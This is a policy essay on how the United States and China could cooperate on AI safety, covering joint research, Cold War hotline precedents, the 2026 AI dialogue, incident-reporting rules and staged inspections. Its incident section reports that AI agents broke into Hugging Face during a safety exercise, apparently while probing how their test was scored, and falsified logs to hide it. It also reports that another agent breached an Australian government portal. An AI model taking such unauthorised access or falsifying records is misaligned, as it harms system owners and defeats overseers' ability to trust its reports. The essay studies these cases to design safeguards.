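The two countries could do some research together whatever they decide about threats. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses the dangers of working with a rival in four areas of safety research. Joint research might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than one's own country, reveal military secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

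These risks vary by topic. Training a model on human feedback can make it safer and more useful, so sharing an improvement in that method also shares a gain in performance. Tests for whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon may reveal what a government knows about such weapons. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification methods and shared protocols are particularly suitable for cooperation. That helps a cooperative regime, because its inspectors will need methods that both sides have tested.

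The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on some technical problems while threatening each other with nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union the basic design of the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, since both wanted to avoid an accidental explosion and the early locks revealed little about the weapons themselves. In 1988 scientists from the two countries measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in a Joint Verification Experiment, which helped to bring the 1974 treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons into force in 1990. American and Chinese engineers could run a similar experiment with power meters or network taps at one ordinary data centre in each country.

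Rival powers can also cooperate while working separately. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, doubts that binding agreements are possible yet and proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own systems safer for its own reasons, and tell the other about new threats and good ways to test for them. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. If a technical exchange seemed too risky, the two sides could discuss their general approach to testing instead.

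Parallel work requires little trust. An American official cannot take a Chinese counterpart's word that they take a risk seriously, but detailed questions will often show whether the Chinese side has thought about it. Sheehan expects that without such contact, each government will assume the other is ignoring safety in order to win. He accepts that parallel work may not be enough. It could reduce accidents and some of the fear behind the race, but it would not require either country to stop a dangerous project.

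Sheehan also insists that the United States should not loosen its chip export controls in return for Chinese safety work, because he thinks a country that treats safety as a concession will do it badly. An enforceable regime may still need benefits that one side can withdraw after a violation. The two governments could make chip sales depend on compliance with the rules but continue basic safety exchanges even during a dispute. If those exchanges stopped, the governments would lose their best source of technical explanations just when they needed to find out whether an alarm was false.

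Scientists already have some of this contact. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries. China became the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers in 2017, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-authors.

Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have also held 14 rounds of unofficial policy talks, known as Track 2 dialogues, since October 2019, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Xiao, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, recommends joint discussions on safety testing and better channels for reporting major incidents. She warns that governments may increasingly mistake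 a technical failure for a deliberate attack. The participants have an interest in presenting the talks as useful, and it is hard to know how much the talks influence either government. But specialists who have already agreed on what their terms mean could at least explain an incident faster than officials meeting for the first time.

Goldstein and Salib make the most far-reaching proposal, a joint laboratory that would combine a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and produce one base model with an American and a Chinese version. They argue that a promise to share models would not be enough, because a state could keep its best model secret and hand over a worse one. They would therefore make the joint laboratory the best in the world, with the highest pay and the largest stock of chips, so that neither state could expect to do better alone.

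In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, merging teams usually lowers the risk. When µ is 2, enmity is 1 and every team's skill is publicly known, the chance of disaster is 67% with five teams and 42% with two. Shared ownership could also reduce enmity, since each state would benefit from the laboratory's success.

The practical obstacles to a joint laboratory are much larger than those to other kinds of cooperation. Goldstein and Salib want the two countries to divide the computing power for running models roughly equally. If the same rule had applied to all AI supercomputers in 2025, the United States would have had to give up about two-fifths of its computing power. Inspectors would still have to look for secret national projects, because a state could send some of its best researchers to the joint laboratory and keep others at home. A laboratory with the best people and the most chips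 from both countries might also reach superintelligence sooner than either country would alone, leaving less time for the safety research that cooperation was supposed to allow.

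## What have the United States and China agreed, and what could be built on it?

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other about AI incidents. Neither government has published more than a few sentences on how this will work, and the two are a long way from running a laboratory together.

### The record so far

An earlier round of official talks, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little more followed until 2026, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*.

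Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) calls this a significant result that received little attention.

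The two countries held the first round of their AI dialogue in September as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it, so the officials in charge of AI risk were also bargaining over tariffs.

The United States and China made their main written commitments at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, on 25 and 26 September. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), contains the same two commitments but uses the term "AI" instead of "SI".

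"SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. The White House claimed that both sides had agreed to use the term, but Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. This may matter later, because negotiators will need a word for AI that far exceeds humans, and Washington now uses the obvious one, "super intelligence", for ordinary chatbots too.

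The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump listed superintelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for closer cooperation. The two sides also agreed to write an action plan for their relationship as a whole. The account mentions neither the incident channel nor military uses of AI.

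A day later, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached an understanding about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions from that interview. The first is that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the second is that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A warship that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would break the first version but perhaps not the second.

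For now, the evidence for this understanding is an American official's account of a private conversation. No written statement from the talks contains it, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons was narrower, but both governments put it in writing.

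Trump was even vaguer. He told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least some minimal limits on AI, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張 (2026), in *特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*).

udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported beforehand that the two governments had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. By the end of the Shenzhen summit, the two governments had a forum and a promised channel, but no published rules about AI development, no inspections and no agreed responses to a violation.

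### What the Cold War hotline could and could not do

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the promised channel to a Cold War "red telephone". In June 1963, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up the original hotline after their messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. They chose a teleprinter because text was easier to translate accurately and gave leaders time to think before they replied.

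The hotline proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate. Soviet commanders could see aircraft leaving an American carrier in the middle of a war, and the message gave them an innocent explanation for the launch.

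The 1963 agreement let leaders send messages but did not require them to report anything. The United States and the Soviet Union added a duty to report in 1971, in an agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. Most of the 1971 provisions have a plausible counterpart for AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves.

| What each side promised in 1971 | Possible promise about AI agents |
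|---|---|
| Guard against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons | Make developers contain and monitor their agents |
| Report at once any accident or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and could lead to nuclear war | Report at once any agent that has entered the other country's systems |
| Try to make the weapon harmless | Stop the agent and help the victim to remove it |
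| Report unidentified objects on its warning systems, or interference with those systems, if they could lead to nuclear war | Ask about an intrusion before treating it as an attack |
| Announce missile launches that will leave its territory in the other's direction | Announce large tests of AI hacking and the network addresses they will use |

The nuclear promises were easier to keep because each government had custody of its own weapons and would soon know if one was missing. AI agents mostly belong to private companies, run in very large numbers, and can enter a foreign computer without their owner noticing.

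A channel is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US Defense Secretary. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The AI channel will need a similar commitment to reply, or one side may not answer in a crisis.

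### What counts as an incident?

In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA described both cases and asked several specialists what a US-China channel should cover.

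Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thinks an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country would probably trigger a report. That rule would have covered both cases if the victim had been Chinese. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. By that standard, the Hugging Face attack might not have required a report from either government, although a rival could mistake such an attack for an act of war.

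Triolo's trigger is better for that reason, but it would produce many more reports. The two states could handle these with a two-level channel, in which technical staff would exchange notices about every confirmed intrusion and pass only the most dangerous ones to the higher level. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders.

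An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* suggests other incidents, including a stolen model and a market crash. These would be harder to include because a government that reports a stolen model reveals, possibly to the thief, that its security has failed, and a market crash can have many causes. Intrusions are a better place to start because both sides can find traces of them.

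### Who reports, and how fast?

The rival government hears about an incident only after the developer has noticed it, told its own government and explained it well enough for officials to act. The Hugging Face case shows how long it can take a developer to notice. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Washington could not have explained the attack to Beijing until four days after it became public.

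That delay matters because it can make an accident look like an attack. Suppose Beijing finds foreign agents in a ministry's computers and sees a 30% chance that Washington sent them on purpose. It expects the United States to report a real accident within a day 80% of the time. If the agents were sent on purpose, it expects Washington to claim an accident within a day 20% of the time. A report within a day would then lower Beijing's estimate of the chance of an attack to about 10%, while a day of silence would raise it to about 63%.

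Now suppose that American companies are so slow to notice their agents' behaviour that the United States can report only 25% of accidents within a day. A prompt report then lowers the chance of an attack only to 26%, and without one, the chance is 31%. Beijing therefore learns almost nothing from a report or its absence, however good the line to Washington is.

The percentages are illustrative, but they support Triolo's point that each government first needs a domestic system that makes companies report serious incidents. Existing laws are poorly suited to this. California's frontier AI law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the reports go to a state emergency office. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents require much faster reporting, within one hour for critical infrastructure, but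 they mainly cover the network that suffers an incident rather than the company whose agent caused it.

A first notice should therefore go out while the facts are still uncertain. A developer that suspects its agents have entered a foreign system might have 12 hours to tell its government, which would have another 12 to pass this on. A fuller report could follow within a few days. Governments would have to accept that some first notices will be wrong, and agree not to treat them as admissions of guilt.

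### How can an accident be told from an attack?

Christopher LaRoche, quoted by The Straits Times, says that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack. An agent's behaviour may look the same whether or not anyone ordered the attack. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to cover their tracks, but the attack was an accident in the sense that nobody had told them to do it.

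The developer holds most of the evidence of this. METR concluded in late August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their test was scored. It could judge this because it had read records of the agents' reasoning, but even a friendly investigator struggled to get a complete set from OpenAI. Beijing would want similar evidence within days, from a company it does not trust, about agents known to falsify logs.

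The best early evidence is therefore something the victim can check for itself. Washington could send the network addresses the agents used, the times they were active and a list of the systems they entered. Chinese engineers would compare these with their own records. Washington could then announce when it would shut the agents down. If the intrusion stopped at that moment, Beijing would know that the sender controlled the agents and had given up whatever access they had gained. An attacker could do the same, but it would have to abandon its attack.

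Some doubt would remain, because a state could call a spying operation an accident after getting what it wanted. A regime can limit this problem by requiring the state where the agents came from to stop them, help repair the damage and delete anything they had copied, whether or not the intrusion was an accident. Repeated accidents could also lead to tougher measures. For example, a third intrusion by one company's agents within a year could entitle the other side to a consultation about how that company controls them.

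Investigators would eventually need the developer's internal records, which may contain trade secrets. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A joint panel of engineers could read the records on the developer's premises and report only whether they supported the explanation.

An incident channel cannot reveal a secret project, because a state hiding one will not report it. But the same staff and equipment could handle the queries that form the first step of an escalation ladder. If officials already exchanged notices about stray AI agents every few weeks, asking why a data centre's power use had doubled would be less alarming.

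### How a regime could grow from here

The two governments could start with steps that need little trust and move on to those that need more.

| Step | What each state would do | What it needs from the other |
|---|---|---|
| **Domestic reporting** | Require developers to report serious incidents quickly | Nothing |
| **Notification** | Pass on incidents above an agreed threshold | A shared definition and staff who answer |
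| **Exchange of test methods** | Compare ways of testing models before release | Technical experts who can speak freely |
| **Trial inspections** | Try out chip counts and power meters at one ordinary data centre | Temporary access |
| **Binding limits** | Accept training limits, permanent inspection and agreed responses | Good results from the trials |

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries would use the new dialogue to share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), thinks they should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. His suggestion fits the early steps well, because each government could impose such duties on its own companies while sharing what it learns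 with the other.

Neither government has publicly proposed trial inspections. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, expect AI commitments to become verifiable mainly through tracking computing power, and suggest the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as a model. But that experiment took place 14 years after Washington and Moscow signed the treaty it helped bring into force.

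AI may advance too quickly to allow that much time. The first round of talks came four months after the May agreement, and two months later no rules for the channel had been published. If the five steps began in December 2026 and took eight months each, binding limits would arrive in spring 2030, and an intelligence recursion could begin well before then.

The MIRI draft avoids this delay by putting chip registration, inspections and limits on training into a single agreement. States would have 120 days to find and register their chips. This approach fits the danger much better if superintelligence is close. But both governments would have to accept intrusive inspection before they have shown that they can run a hotline, and nothing in the 2026 talks suggests that either would sign such an agreement.

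Taking several steps at once would be a reasonable compromise. Each state can already test power meters and chip registers at its own data centres without asking its rival. American and Chinese engineers could also draft the technical parts of a stricter agreement without committing their governments to sign. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement only eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, when both governments were frightened and wanted something they could adopt quickly. If a serious AI incident had the same effect, having a tested inspection method and a draft text ready would save negotiators months. An incident might also end the talks, which is a good reason to start this work before one happens.

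### Who else would have to take part?

Companies have to come first because they own the agents and the logs. OpenAI has called on governments and critical infrastructure operators around the world to set up secure channels to share security concerns and emerging threats, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). A government channel to Beijing will need trained contacts inside each leading laboratory who can answer questions at night and have the authority to switch off a system.

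A chip register would depend on the places that make chips and chipmaking machines, above all Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The chipmaker TSMC is based in Taiwan, but Beijing claims the island and would object to any agreement that treated Taiwan's government as a party. Inspectors could perhaps work under a contract with TSMC, although the authorities in Taipei would still have to let them in.

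Countries that host data centres matter more than the bilateral talks imply. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power by renting data centres abroad, and another 7% from smuggled chips. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports these estimates, which predate the latest American restrictions. If the rental estimate is roughly right, inspectors limited to sites in the United States and China could miss that share of China's advanced computing power, so the host countries would have to grant access too.

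A channel open only to the United States and China would not cover some incidents that harm other states. The breach of the Australian portal, for example, involved an American company's agent and had nothing to do with China. Washington and Beijing could let other governments send and receive notices without giving them a vote on how the channel works. This would also make it harder for a third country to start a crisis by routing its agents through American or Chinese computers.

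Some states may resist rules that two superpowers have written for them. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to Asia Times (2026). The United States leads a declaration on responsible military use of AI, which Brundage and Werner note 58 countries had endorsed by April 2025. China is not one of them. Each superpower could use its own group to spread reporting rules that both had accepted, but the two groups could also become rival blocs with incompatible rules.

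### What stands in the way?

Trump is openly hostile to international limits. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* reports that he told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation," and said he would not allow anything to "control or stifle" AI. In the same speech he said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He might not regard a bilateral deal he had negotiated himself as globalist regulation, but training limits would be hard to describe as anything but control.

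He also believes that the United States has little need for a deal. In September he put the American lead at a year or more, well above the six to nine months that most measurements support, and said that he was "not looking to open it up" to China. Chan thinks this confidence helps explain why Trump allowed the talks at all. The same confidence may permit a hotline, which gives away almost nothing, but rule out trial inspections of American data centres.

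The September calls for a slowdown from the leaders of American laboratories have not changed Trump's position. He answered that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Dario Amodei of Anthropic had announced a precautionary slowdown but warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead. Sam Altman, who also slowed OpenAI's development, wrote that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". A cooperative regime is supposed to solve this problem of competition, since a company can slow down for longer if it knows that its foreign rivals are doing the same.

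His government has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. The auditors might uncover incidents that companies would otherwise miss. But Beijing has no reason to rely on promises that the companies can drop, and a voluntary accord does not let Washington require a company to report incidents within hours.

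Chip controls are the most immediate source of friction. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. China's commerce ministry said this violated the understandings between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures. But a week later it extended the suspension of its own export restrictions on several critical minerals.

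The new controls could make inspection easier by leaving fewer Chinese projects in foreign data centres. They also make it harder to persuade Beijing that AI safety talks are about safety. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators already saw the September summit as an attempt by a worried United States to hold China back. If Washington tightens controls whatever China does, it cannot offer to relax them as a reward for compliance, and China has less to lose by breaking an agreement.

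Domestic politics could help or hinder further agreement. After the Republicans lost the midterm elections in November, critics of China in Washington pressed for tougher measures. Meanwhile, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. In Beijing, Xi has reason to keep relations calm before a Communist Party congress in 2027.

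Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most the relationship allows. He is probably right about binding limits for the next year or two. But setting a reporting deadline, staffing the channel and agreeing on what counts as an intrusion would not require either side to slow down, and the two governments could finish that work before another agent gets into a system it should not be in.
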